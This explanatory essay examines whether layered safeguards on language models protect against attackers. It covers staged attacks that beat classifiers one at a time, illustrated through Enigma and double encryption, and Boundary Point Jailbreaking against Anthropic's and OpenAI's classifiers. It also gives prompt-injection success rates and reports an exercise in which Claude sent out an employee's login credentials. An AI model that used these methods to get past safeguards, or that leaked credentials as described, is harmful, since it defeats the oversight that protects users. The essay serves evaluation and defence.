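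Adding the other six layers to the guard model reduced successful attacks from 3.0% to 2.3% but raised false refusals from 26% to 83%. Few developers would accept so many more false refusals for so small a reduction in attacks. The harmless requests were more difficult than ordinary traffic because most of them resembled harmful ones, but a working chemist or biologist may send many like them. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the middle probe to block about 1% of general instructions, yet it blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the main test, so testing only on easier text would have hidden the problem.

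### Deployed systems

These figures do not describe the safeguards around today's leading models. Vicuna and Llama 2 are much smaller and older. Five of the seven safeguards hardly affected the attacks on Vicuna. All the attacks used a single message, while real attackers can spread a request over a long conversation. Alotaibi and Ahmed say their work does not establish that the same pattern holds in frontier models or proprietary systems.

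The grading is also uncertain. An automated grader labeled each answer as harmful or not. One of the researchers checked 618 answers, mostly ones that were difficult for the grader, and judged more of them harmful than the grader had. Using the human labels where they existed changed the control from 0.62 to 0.59, and still no pair was above it, so the main conclusion held.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's method is more useful than their percentages, but it works best on weak safeguards. The correlation between two layers' failures can't be calculated if one layer never fails, and it is unreliable if one rarely fails. The guard model's correlations with the other safeguards were all close to zero because it blocked nearly everything. Anthropic's paid testers found only one serious vulnerability in its latest classifiers, too few to show whether the layers fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that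 finding a measurement that works on effective safeguards is an open problem.

The same problem arises outside chatbots. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) compares fixed rules with language models as checks on the actions of AI agents. It uses a similar analysis of case difficulty and also cannot separate the correlation caused by hard cases from any caused by the checks themselves.

Anthropic's trials give some evidence that layers in commercial systems complement each other. The company's first output classifier stopped most of the attacks that had got past the other layers, and its later probe adds to what a separate classifier catches.

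This is consistent with Alotaibi and Ahmed's poor results, since they tested different and mostly weaker layers, but it suggests that such results are not inevitable. Pairing a probe that reads activations with a classifier that reads text is a reasonable attempt at forced diversity. However, Anthropic was testing its own safeguards, and an adaptive attacker could still look for prompts that are hard for both layers to classify, or attack the layers in stages instead of searching for one prompt that defeats them all.

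## Can an attacker defeat the layers one at a time?

Layers that fail independently can still give far less protection than the product rule predicts if an attacker can work on them separately. Suppose that three layers resemble padlocks with 10,000 possible combinations each. An attacker who learns only whether all three are open has to search for the three combinations jointly, and there are

10,000 × 10,000 × 10,000 = 10¹²

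possibilities. An attacker who can tell when the first lock opens can keep that combination and move on to the next lock. This takes at most

10,000 + 10,000 + 10,000 = 30,000

attempts. At one attempt per second, the joint search could take 32,000 years, while the separate search would take little more than eight hours. A fourth lock would multiply the joint search by 10,000 but add less than three hours to the separate one.

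To defeat the layers one at a time, an attacker needs some sign that a layer has failed, and a solution to that layer that still works when combined with solutions to the others. The layers don't have to share a weakness, so this is a different problem from correlated failure. Codebreakers have used this approach since at least the 1930s.

### Enigma's plugboard

The German armed forces used the Enigma machine to encrypt radio messages before and during the Second World War. When an operator pressed a key, current flowed through a plugboard, three rotors and a reflector, then back through the rotors and plugboard to a lamp that showed the encrypted letter. The plugboard had six cables, each swapping two letters. The rotors were wired wheels that turned as the operator typed. They could go into the machine in six orders, and each had 26 starting positions.

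According to *Rejewski's Catalog* (Kuhl, 2007), the Enigma's rotors had 6 × 26³ = 105,456 settings and its plugboard had 100,391,791,500, which makes about 10¹⁶ combinations. No one in the 1930s could have tried them all, but the Polish mathematician Marian Rejewski found a way to search for the rotor setting without knowing anything about the plugboard.

He exploited a German precaution against radio interference. For each message, the operator chose three letters as a key, typed them twice, and sent the six encrypted letters at the start of the message. The first and fourth encrypted letters therefore stood for the same original letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth. Until 1938, all operators on a network encrypted these keys from the same starting position each day.

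*An Application of the Theory of Permutations in Breaking the Enigma Cipher* (Rejewski, 1980) gives an example in which three messages begin *dmq vbn*, *von puy* and *puc fmq*. Pairing each message's first letter with its fourth links *d* to *v*, *v* to *p* and *p* to *f*. With about 80 messages from the same day, a codebreaker could usually follow such chains until each returned to its starting letter. In the example, the alphabet formed two loops of ten letters, two of two and two of one.

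The plugboard changes which letters are in the loops but not how long the loops are. Let S be the swaps that the plugboard makes, and let G₁ and G₄ be the effects of the rotors and reflector on the first and fourth letters. Each letter passes through the plugboard on the way in and again on the way out, so the step from the first encrypted letter to the fourth is

(S G₁ S⁻¹)(S G₄ S⁻¹) = S (G₁G₄) S⁻¹.

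The two plugboard steps in the middle cancel out. The remaining two only rename the letters, which doesn't change the loop lengths, just as guests at several round tables can swap name badges without changing how many people sit at each table. The loop lengths therefore depend only on the rotors and reflector, so an attacker can ignore the 100 billion plugboard settings and search only the 105,456 rotor settings.

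The Polish team built a device to find the loop lengths for every rotor setting and recorded them in a card catalogue. This took over a year, but afterwards they could usually find a day's key in about 20 minutes. Once they had the rotor setting, they could work out the plugboard by comparing the letters in the intercepted loops with those the machine produced without cables.

No copy of the catalogue seems to survive, so Kuhl recreated it by computer. The rotor settings produced 21,230 different patterns of loop lengths, and 11,466 of these (54%) belonged to only one setting. Patterns shared by several settings came up more often, so if the Germans chose settings at random, Kuhl's counts imply that the pattern would identify a single setting on only 11% of days, and leave ten or fewer on 39%. The most common pattern fitted 1,771 settings, but even that is tiny compared with 10¹⁶.

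More plugboard settings would not have stopped this attack, because adding cables does not change the loop lengths. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, calculates that ten cables, the number the Germans adopted as standard in 1941, allow about 150 trillion settings, 1,500 times as many as six cables allow. Miller attributes the Germans' misplaced confidence in Enigma partly to the enormous number of possible settings.

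Changes to the rest of the system hindered the Poles more than the plugboard did. A new reflector in November 1937 forced them to start the catalogue again. In September 1938, operators began choosing a different starting position for each message, which made the catalogue useless for most German traffic. But operators still encrypted each message key twice, so Rejewski's colleague Henryk Zygalski could use another pattern that the plugboard did not affect. The plugboard was still worth having because it was a strong layer against the hand methods that could fairly easily solve versions of Enigma without one. But it did not make it harder to find the rotor setting with the catalogue.

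### Meeting in the middle

Rejewski needed the Germans to repeat their message keys, but double encryption has a similar weakness even when everyone uses it correctly. Suppose a sender encrypts a message with a 56-bit DES key and then encrypts the result with a second one. There are 2¹¹² possible pairs of keys. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman pointed out in 1977 that an attacker need not try every pair. If the attacker has a message along with its encrypted form, they can work from both ends:

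1. Encrypt the message with every possible first key and store the 2⁵⁶ results.
2. Decrypt the encrypted form with every possible second key and look up each result in the store. A match means that the two keys meet at the same text in the middle.
3. Test the matching pairs on a second known message, because many of them will be coincidences.

The first two steps take

2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷

operations, only twice as many as trying every key for a single encryption. DES works on blocks of 64 bits, so about 2⁴⁸ wrong pairs of keys will match by chance on the first message. Hardly any will also match on the second, and testing them adds little to the total.

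This saving requires a lot of memory. If each stored result and its key take up 15 bytes, storing them all takes about a million terabytes. An attacker with a thousandth of that memory could store the results in a thousand batches, one at a time, and repeat the second step for each. This would take about 2⁶⁶ operations, which is many more than 2⁵⁷ but still far fewer than 2¹¹².

The result is consistent with the theorems on cascades of ciphers, which generally guarantee only the strength of a single layer. Diffie and Hellman recommended encrypting at least three times. The same kind of attack on triple encryption takes about 2¹¹² operations, so designers need a third layer to get the strength they might have expected from two.

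The attacker in this case can compute each half of the encryption themselves, so they never have to ask the sender's system whether a guess was right. Less informative error messages therefore cannot stop them from searching each half separately.

### A staged attack on a model's safeguards

McKenzie and colleagues tested whether attackers could use a similar approach against the safeguards around a language model. They work mainly at FAR.AI, a research organisation, and AISI, which funded the study. They released the study in 2025 and published it in the proceedings of AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026.

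The team guarded Qwen3-14B, a model anyone can download, with an input classifier and an output classifier. They compared several open models as classifiers. The best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model that they gave instructions and a few examples for judging whether a text was harmful. It did better than ShieldGemma, which other developers had trained specially as a classifier from the same base model.

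The main test used ClearHarm, a set of weapons-related requests that have no plausible innocent purpose. An attack counted as a success only if an automated judge gave the answer full marks for being both specific and convincing. McKenzie and colleagues first tried three existing attacks, with 40 to 1,000 attempts per request. None of these attacks adapts to a pipeline of several layers, and none got a fully harmful answer past the Gemma 2 classifiers.

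They then designed a staged attack, which finds a way past each layer in turn and combines the results in a single request.

| Attack on the Gemma 2 pipeline | Information from the target | Attack success rate | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three existing attacks | Only the pipeline's responses | 0% | Not comparable |
| Staged attack | Responses, and which layer blocked each request | 71% | 507 GPU-hours, about $1,000 |
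| Staged attack developed on a stand-in pipeline | Responses, plus some checks against individual layers | 33% | 15 GPU-hours, about $30 |

A GPU-hour is an hour's use of one specialised processor, here an Nvidia H100. The costs exclude the considerable computing time the team spent finding settings that worked, but they are small enough for one person to afford. The four finished attacks varied in how well they worked, and the 71% comes from the best one. That figure counts a request as successful if any of 40 rewordings got through.

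The third attack is meant to simulate an attacker who cannot tell which layer blocked a request. The team developed it on their own pipeline, with classifiers built from a different model and simpler instructions, and then used it on the target. However, to save time, they picked the most promising versions by testing them against the target's individual classifiers. A real attacker without that access would have to test each combination on the whole pipeline. McKenzie and colleagues argue that this would work in principle, but the 33% does not measure how often it would succeed.

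An attack developed elsewhere also gives the defender less to notice. This one needed 40 queries to the target for each harmful request, not counting the checks used to select it. The main staged attack, by contrast, began with 20 searches against the input classifier. Each search ran for 1,024 rounds, and each round tested candidates on 16 harmful requests. This implies over 300,000 requests before the team started on the output classifier. The team ran the whole pipeline themselves, so nobody was monitoring their account.

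### How far the result applies to commercial systems

The 71% success rate is probably a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against a commercial product, and it could be too high or too low. The pipeline's strict classifiers helped the defence, but few companies' customers would tolerate its 15% rate of false refusals. On the other hand, the classifiers were small open models not specifically trained to resist such attacks, and a large developer can afford better ones.

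The output classifier also checked each answer only after the model had finished writing it, whereas commercial systems may check the text as it appears. McKenzie and colleagues say the attack they developed on the stand-in pipeline would not work against a system that does this. But users of such a system may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the classifier stops it, and an attacker could try to collect several beginnings.

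Researchers have also reported finding vulnerabilities in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their components separately. This suggests the approach can work on more than weak, home-made pipelines. But both models date from 2025, and Anthropic has since redesigned its classifiers.

McKenzie and colleagues write that "defense-in-depth works". They point out that their best classifiers stopped every existing attack on ClearHarm, and that even the staged attack succeeded less often than the best existing attack did on the unguarded model. So the layers gave partial protection against an attacker who had studied them.

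Some of this protection came from the solutions interfering with one another. Text that helped the request past the classifiers also distracted the main model, which sometimes gave a less helpful answer or strayed from the subject. Safeguards around a language model all act on the same conversation, so getting past one can make another harder to defeat, unlike in the padlock example. Relying on this interference would be risky, because the team optimised each stage without much regard for the others and expects that future attacks could take the interference into account.

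### What the remedies cost

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making it harder to tell which layer blocked a request. Even when a system does not disclose which one did, an attacker may be able to infer it from differences across successive queries, as with GPT-5. They suggest having the main model write every refusal, even when a classifier made the decision, so that all refusals look alike.

This would use some extra computing power, but the larger drawback would be for honest users. A chemist whose request triggers the input classifier might only need to reword it, but may need to ask for something different if the answer triggers the output classifier. If all refusals look alike, the chemist can't tell which change to make. Companies that build products on the model would also find it harder to work out why their customers' requests fail.

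Response times can reveal the same information. If the input classifier blocks a request immediately, the refusal arrives sooner than one from the output classifier, which has to wait for an answer to check. The proposed remedy is to run every request through all the stages, even after one has flagged it. This adds little overhead if the safeguards block few requests. The overhead is much larger in a cascade, because the developer would have to run the second classifier on every request, or delay every answer by the time that would take, to hide which requests the first stage flagged.

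If users see an answer as the model writes it and the text stops halfway through a sentence, they can also guess that the output classifier intervened. The developer can prevent this by holding back the whole answer until the check is complete, but then every user has to wait. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that developers can remove all such clues, and point out that attackers have used timing to extract secret keys from encryption software.

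Attacks developed on a stand-in pipeline are harder to prevent, because the attacker does most of the work elsewhere. The team advises developers to keep their classifiers and any closely related models private, and to make them unlike the models an attacker can obtain. A developer could train a classifier on private data, or build it from a model it has never released. This is expensive for a small company, which may have little choice but to use a public classifier. Keeping classifiers private also disadvantages other developers, who use openly released classifiers and moderation services to protect their own products, and outside researchers, who use them to look for weaknesses.

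The team did not test any of these remedies. The drop from 71% to 33% does not measure how much hiding the layers would help, because the two attacks also differed in how the team developed them and how much computing power they used.

Another option is to have one classifier judge the request and the answer together, as Anthropic now does, so that an attacker can't work on the two checks separately. McKenzie and colleagues withheld the request from their output classifier because they worried that whatever fooled the input classifier might fool the output classifier too. A developer may have to choose between layers that an attacker can defeat one at a time and layers that are more likely to fail together.

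### Kerckhoffs's principle and hidden layers

Making all refusals look alike hides information from attackers, but this need not conflict with Kerckhoffs's principle that only the key should have to stay secret. A developer could announce that its refusals all look alike without making them any more informative. Similarly, many websites show the same error message whether the username or the password is wrong. Everyone knows how the login works, but an attacker still learns less from each attempt than if the message identified the error.

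Private classifiers fit the principle less well. An attacker who obtains copies of them can practise on each one separately, without needing to see a refusal from the real system. This resembles the attack on double encryption, in which the attacker computes each half separately. Making refusals look alike therefore helps only while the attacker has no access to copies of the classifiers or to models similar enough to stand in for them.

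A classifier's secret weights differ from a cipher's key because the cipher's owner picks the key at random, so knowing one key doesn't help an attacker find another. Two classifiers trained to recognise the same dangerous requests will probably share some weaknesses, even if both developers keep the weights secret. For the same reason, a replacement classifier may share the old one's weaknesses.

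The wiring of Enigma's rotors was a secret of this kind. Miller calculates that the machine had about 3 × 10¹¹⁴ possible configurations for someone who knew nothing about its wiring, but only about 10²³ for the Allied codebreakers, who knew the wiring and the usual number of cables. Rejewski had worked out the wiring with the help of tables of keys that French intelligence supplied in December 1932. The Germans added new rotors but never rewired the existing ones during the war, so the codebreakers still knew the wiring of the existing rotors.

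Developers can still slow attackers down by hiding which layer blocked an attempt, and most attackers will never obtain a copy of the classifiers. But to find out how strong the layers are without that secrecy, developers should let their testers see which layer blocked each attempt, and preferably give them the classifiers too.

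## What can tests by weaker testers show about stronger attackers?

Testers who have copies of every classifier may still have less skill or time than the attackers a developer fears. If they get through, the developer learns that the layers have a weakness that someone of their ability can find. If they fail, the layers may be strong, or the testers may have lacked the skill or time to find a weakness.

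### What each kind of test can establish

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first write down what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what else they are assuming. They should then list the safeguards, gather evidence that these are sufficient, and plan to reassess them regularly. Finally, they should decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify relying on the safeguards. The institute also advises developers to have outsiders gather or review the evidence.

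Designers need to write down which attacker they assume, because that determines whether a successful attack counts against their safeguard. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic described its new standard of protection as suitable against "sophisticated non-state attackers", but Sharma and colleagues had assumed a non-expert when they designed the company's classifiers. If a team of specialists breaks the classifiers, this counts against Anthropic's description but not against a design meant to stop non-experts.

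The easiest test is to run a fixed set of known attacks. Anyone can repeat it, and it is a good way to check that a new version keeps the protection the old one had. But it shows little about attacks outside the set. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had language models invent attacks on AI agents and compared them with attacks in existing benchmarks. The similarity was only 0.02 to 0.14, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

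Timed tests by human red teams also give an estimate of effort, but it depends on whether one counts only the successful tester's hours or everyone's. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one serious vulnerability in Anthropic's latest classifiers took 30 hours to discover, while all the testers together spent about 1,736 hours. An attacker who already employs the right expert would need about 30 hours of work, but one who has to hire people without knowing which of them will succeed would need closer to the total.

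The same problem affects comparisons between designs. Four jailbreaks got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions against Anthropic's older pair of classifiers, after a self-reported average of 27 hours. Only one jailbreak did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. These times exclude testers who never succeeded, so they understate how long a typical tester would need.

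A bug bounty pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report, which can attract people the developer would not have thought to recruit. But it tests the safeguards only against people who find the reward worth the effort, and someone with a universal jailbreak might earn more by selling it elsewhere. Anthropic runs a bounty and also pays contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

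Automated search can make hundreds of thousands of attempts and repeat the test on every new version. But it may fail because the search method is weak, even when the safeguard can be beaten. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), by AISI's red team, reports that random search never beat a simple classifier built from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, while the team's own method did so in about 25,000 to 30,000 queries. A developer who had tried only random search would have thought the classifier much stronger than it was. Using several attackers reduces this risk. Jain and colleagues pooled the results of three leading language models and found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best model had found alone.

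Developers can also test with some layers switched off. In one Anthropic test, an attacking program had 100 attempts in each environment to hijack an AI agent that was using a web browser. Claude Opus 4.5 let through 8.0% of attacks with no other safeguards, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards and 1.4% with its newer ones. The difference between the first two figures could be chance, so the older safeguards may have added nothing against this program. They might still have stopped kinds of attack that the program never tried.

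A reported attack success rate means little without a list of the layers that were switched on. Attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 had a success rate of zero in browser tests, but The Decoder points out that this holds only with a feature that adds two further layers, one that scans incoming data for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions.

### No successes in 10,000 attempts

Suppose that testers make 10,000 attempts and all of them fail. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all 10,000 fail is (1 − p)^10,000. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians usually set that chance to 5%:

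(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/10,000.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. This is a 95% limit because, if the true rate were higher, the testers would have had at least a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

A rate of 3 in 10,000 sounds low, but an attacker who made another 10,000 attempts at that rate would have a 95% chance of success. The test therefore gives little reassurance about anyone who can try as often as the testers did. To keep an attacker's overall chance below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.051 divided by the number of attempts. Testers who want to show this with the same confidence need

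3 / 0.051 ≈ 59

failed attempts for each one the attacker might make. For an attacker who makes 10,000 attempts, that is more than half a million.

Real attempts are also rarely independent, because people tend to try variations on one idea. If the 10,000 attempts came from 20 people who made 500 each, and success depends mainly on who is trying, the effective sample is closer to 20. If all 20 failed, as many as 14% of such people might still be able to get through.

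The calculation applies only to attackers like those in the test, which is its most serious limitation. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case in which all 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed. By the formula above, the success rate for similar attempts is probably below 0.05%. Willison accepted that these attacks had become much harder, but pointed out that a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. He advised against using such a system where a successful attack could cause irreversible damage.

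A larger sample helps only if it is likely to include people skilled enough to break the system. Anthropic's public demonstration in February 2025 had 339 participants. If one in every thousand potential participants could have broken the system in an afternoon, there would still have been a 71% chance that no one that skilled took part.

The type of attack matters too. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment without additional safeguards, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface.

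Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an even larger difference. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. But in an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious prompt, and Claude sent out the employee's login credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The instructions came from the user, whom Claude is supposed to obey, so it had little reason to treat them as an attack. Thousands more attempts at ordinary prompt injection would not have revealed this weakness.

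### From one attempt to many

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Companies have begun to publish success rates for single and repeated prompt injections, so we can compare this prediction with measurements. The figures for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic, and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The tests were not all the same, so the rows do not measure progress from one model to the next.

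| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

Success grew more slowly than predicted in every row, though rounding may explain the gap for Opus 4.7. A single-attempt rate of 0.055% would round to 0.1% and give a predicted success rate of 5.4% after 100 attempts.

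Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts. A likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. The attacker soon succeeds on the easy ones, so further attempts go mostly to the hard ones. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of succeeding against 63% of the targets and no chance against the rest, the success rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after 100, which is very close to the measurements.

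The other 37% may still be vulnerable. If each attempt on them had a 0.02% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded on 64% of all targets after 100 attempts, instead of 63%, but on about 95% after 10,000. A test that stops at 100 attempts can't distinguish targets with this small chance of failure from safe ones, although they would be much worse for a developer whose attackers use automated tools.

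Some researchers have looked for a regular curve that would allow such extrapolation. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which success followed a power law as the number of attempts grew. It also cites a derivation of this pattern from many separate problems, each following the formula for independent attempts at its own rate. A power law may fit the measured range well, but nobody can be sure it holds for the hardest targets, because few of them have been broken in testing.

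When an attacker learns from failed attempts, its chance of success can rise faster over repeated attempts than it would if each attempt were independent. Jain and colleagues tested this in 21 scenarios, using language models as attackers. The attackers could read the defending model's earlier replies and change their approach, while the defender treated each round as a new conversation. The attackers succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time over 15 rounds.

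Even a first-round success rate of 1% would give only 14% after 15 independent attempts, so the highest result suggests that the attackers learned something. This is weak evidence, because there were very few first-round successes. Still, a developer who tested only the first round would have thought the models almost immune.

The success rate for a single attempt poorly predicts what a persistent attacker will achieve. As attempts increase, differences between targets slow the growth in success, while attackers' learning from earlier attempts speeds it up, and the balance between these two effects may change. Developers need to measure success at the number of attempts they expect from real attackers, or at a higher number.

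### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026, AISI published a case in which a stronger attacker beat safeguards that had done well in human testing. The attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is an automated black-box search for universal jailbreaks. Its only feedback is whether the safeguards blocked each request. Davies and colleagues used it on the classifiers that guarded Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse, and on OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

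The team then asked each model harmful questions that the search had not used, and scored the answers for specific technical details.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

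The queries and costs are for developing the jailbreaks. Without the attack, the average score was 0% in each case. Anthropic confirmed that the result would have met its standard for a universal jailbreak. The averages leave out attempts that produced no answer, so a single request is less likely to get a useful reply than these scores might suggest.

In the February 2025 demonstration, people tested an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers for about 3,700 hours and found only one universal jailbreak. Davies and colleagues note that these participants had more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Their one universal jailbreak therefore took about half as many queries as the program used. The two tests differed in many ways, but they provide no evidence that the program needed fewer attempts than people did. The program did cost far less, at about a twentieth of a cent per query,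 and it could keep going without skilled people to think of each attempt.

The $330 covers only running the finished method. Davies and colleagues spent months developing it, and left important details out of the paper to make the method harder to copy. The AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the institute's help. A new group's first attack would therefore cost far more than $330, but its later attacks might not.

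The developers had also agreed not to ban the accounts the team used. An ordinary account that sent hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them blocked, would probably have been banned. Davies and colleagues recommend that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because the attack is hard to stop by judging each request separately. The program also did not have to overcome the main models' trained refusal, since the team used a simple jailbreak that people had already found. The result therefore measures only the classifiers, against an attacker who has already got past the other layers.

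AISI's team had more skill, money, time and attempts than the attackers Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop. Its success shows that surviving thousands of hours of human testing was poor evidence of how the classifiers would perform against a well-equipped team. It does not show that they fail against the less capable attackers Anthropic had in mind.

### Which classifiers the institute tested

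The system AISI attacked was probably not Anthropic's latest design, in which a probe reads the main model's activations. Davies and colleagues tested the classifiers in use on 27 November 2025. Cunningham and colleagues began their month-long trial of the probe-based system on Sonnet 4.5's traffic on 1 December. The system did not yet block anyone during that trial.

The system also differed from the one in the February 2025 demonstration. The February version guarded an older model and was tested with questions about chemical weapons, whereas AISI asked about biology. So the widely quoted comparison between 3,700 hours and $330 is between two versions of the same approach, about ten months apart. The later version was probably at least as strong, but AISI did not test the two side by side.

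Davies and colleagues report that Anthropic reproduced the attack and found, in a preliminary analysis, that probes may resist it better than classifiers that read text. They give no figures. The human testing of the probe-based system is encouraging but inconclusive. The testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. At that rate, someone who made 660,000 attempts would expect to find about three and would have a 96% chance of finding at least one. This assumes the attacker is no more skilled than the paid testers.

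### Giving testers an advantage

If a developer cannot recruit testers as strong as the attackers it fears, it can give weaker testers an advantage to compensate. Which advantage it chooses depends on what it assumes makes those attackers strong.

Extra access helps weaker testers if information can replace skill. Testers who can see a classifier's weights or confidence scores don't have to infer its weaknesses from refusals. If good testers with white-box access fail, an equally good attacker with black-box access will probably fail too. But testers also need a suitable method. Carlini and Wagner had a complete copy of one image detector, but their first attack tailored to it did badly. Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded with less information than most earlier automated methods need, so giving those earlier methods more information might not have produced the same result.

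Giving testers a larger budget is a good way to simulate a stronger attacker who does more of what the testers do. Many criminals are probably like this, since they can buy more accounts and computing time but have no new ideas. A larger budget is a worse substitute for skill. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in scenarios where the search program had failed, and the program might have kept failing even if it had run for longer.

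A developer can also assume that the attacker will beat some of the layers, and test what remains. AISI did this when it used accounts exempt from bans and supplied a jailbreak for the main model. This is especially useful because the testers don't need to know how a stronger attacker would beat the missing layers. It would also have been useful before Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt. Anthropic concluded that once the employee had given Claude the prompt, the only effective defence would have been fixed limits on which files Claude could read and where it could send data. Developers can test those limits by letting testers control the agent directly, without waiting for someone to find a prompt that takes it over.

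However, such a test does not measure the success rate against the whole system. An attack that beats the remaining layers may fail once the others are switched back on, as happened to some extent in the staged attack by McKenzie and colleagues. If the remaining layers hold, the developer has good evidence that the system can survive the loss of the others, but if they fail, the developer knows only that the system's safety depends on the layers that were switched off.

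### Extrapolating from differences in capability

Another approach is to measure how attack success changes with the abilities of the attacker and target, then extrapolate to untested attackers. Panfilov and colleagues did this with language models. They trained 22 open models to stop refusing harmful requests so that the models could serve as attackers, and tested them against 29 target models in more than 600 pairings. Each attacker used up to four kinds of jailbreak that resemble human methods, with up to 25 attempts on each of 50 harmful requests. For each pairing, the team recorded the success rate of the most effective kind.

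Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by the share of questions a model answers correctly on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. To calculate the gap, they first converted each score *s* to its log-odds:

L(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)).

This treats an improvement from 98% to 99% as much larger than one from 50% to 51%, because it halves the number of errors. The capability gap is the attacker's log-odds minus the target's:

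gap = L(attacker's score) − L(target's score).

They then fitted a straight line between the gap and the log-odds of a successful attack. For the median target, the line was

L(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

If attacker and target are equally capable, the gap is zero and the predicted success rate is 31%. That rate falls quickly as the target becomes more capable than the attacker. To forecast human testers' success, Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a person would score 89.8%. Their line gives the following predictions.

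| Target's score on MMLU-Pro | Predicted success rate of a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The trend has some support outside the data used to fit it. The curve for Qwen2.5, a family of open models, closely matched the success rates against leading commercial models that the team had held back for testing. Those commercial models were all more capable than every attacker in the study, so the match supports the forecast that attackers weaker than their target will struggle. It gives much less support to the reverse forecast for attackers more capable than a well-guarded target.

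Four early Llama models don't fit even that reverse forecast. They resisted attackers far more capable than themselves, probably because of unusually heavy safety training, and the team excluded them when calculating the median line. General knowledge therefore doesn't determine how well a model resists attack, and it probably doesn't determine how well a model attacks either. Attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and philosophy than with their scores in science and mathematics. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that a weak model specially trained in jailbreaking might do better than its score predicts.

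Models with similar overall scores can also differ widely in particular scenarios. Jain and colleagues found similar overall attack success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario attackers succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% of the time against GPT-5.4. Agreement between the models' rankings across scenarios was only 0.21, where 1 means the same order every time. A real attacker can look for the scenario in which the target is weakest, so an average across scenarios may understate the risk.

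The forecast also assumes that future attackers will use similar methods. Panfilov and colleagues found that a more effective kind of jailbreak shifted the whole curve, letting attackers succeed against more capable targets. The trend does not cover Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because its program does not need a capable language model to write the attacks. The trend also mainly concerns the models' own resistance to persuasion. Classifiers around a model may respond differently, especially if they are much less capable than the model they guard.

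Even if the forecast is correct, developers may wrongly conclude that their safeguards have improved when human testers find fewer jailbreaks. Testers will find fewer as models overtake them, but the formula depends only on the capability gap between attacker and target, so it predicts the same 31% success rate for any attacker as capable as the target, however capable both become. An attacker with access to a model that matches the target could therefore do as well as before. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open model.

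## Can detection and response make up for barriers that give way?

Because tests can underestimate an attacker, some designers plan for their barriers to fail. Security planners at nuclear sites assume that a determined intruder with good tools will eventually get through any fence, wall or door, and they use these barriers mainly to delay the intruder until guards arrive. AI developers can similarly watch for signs of an attack across many requests, then suspend the account or repair the weakness before the attacker has gained much.

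### Detect, delay, respond

In this model of physical security, sensors detect an intruder, barriers delay them, and guards respond. The guards arrive in time if

time the intruder still needs after detection > time the guards need to arrive.

Delay helps responders only after the intruder has been detected. A wall that takes an hour to break through gives them no extra time if the alarm sounds only once the intruder is on the other side.

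If the barriers hold up an intruder for five minutes after the alarm and the guards need four, the guards arrive with a minute to spare. An intruder who works twice as fast needs two and a half minutes and finishes a minute and a half before the guards arrive. Earlier detection can make up for this. If a sensor on an outer fence raises the alarm when an ordinary intruder still has nine minutes of work left, the fast one has four and a half, and the guards arrive in time.

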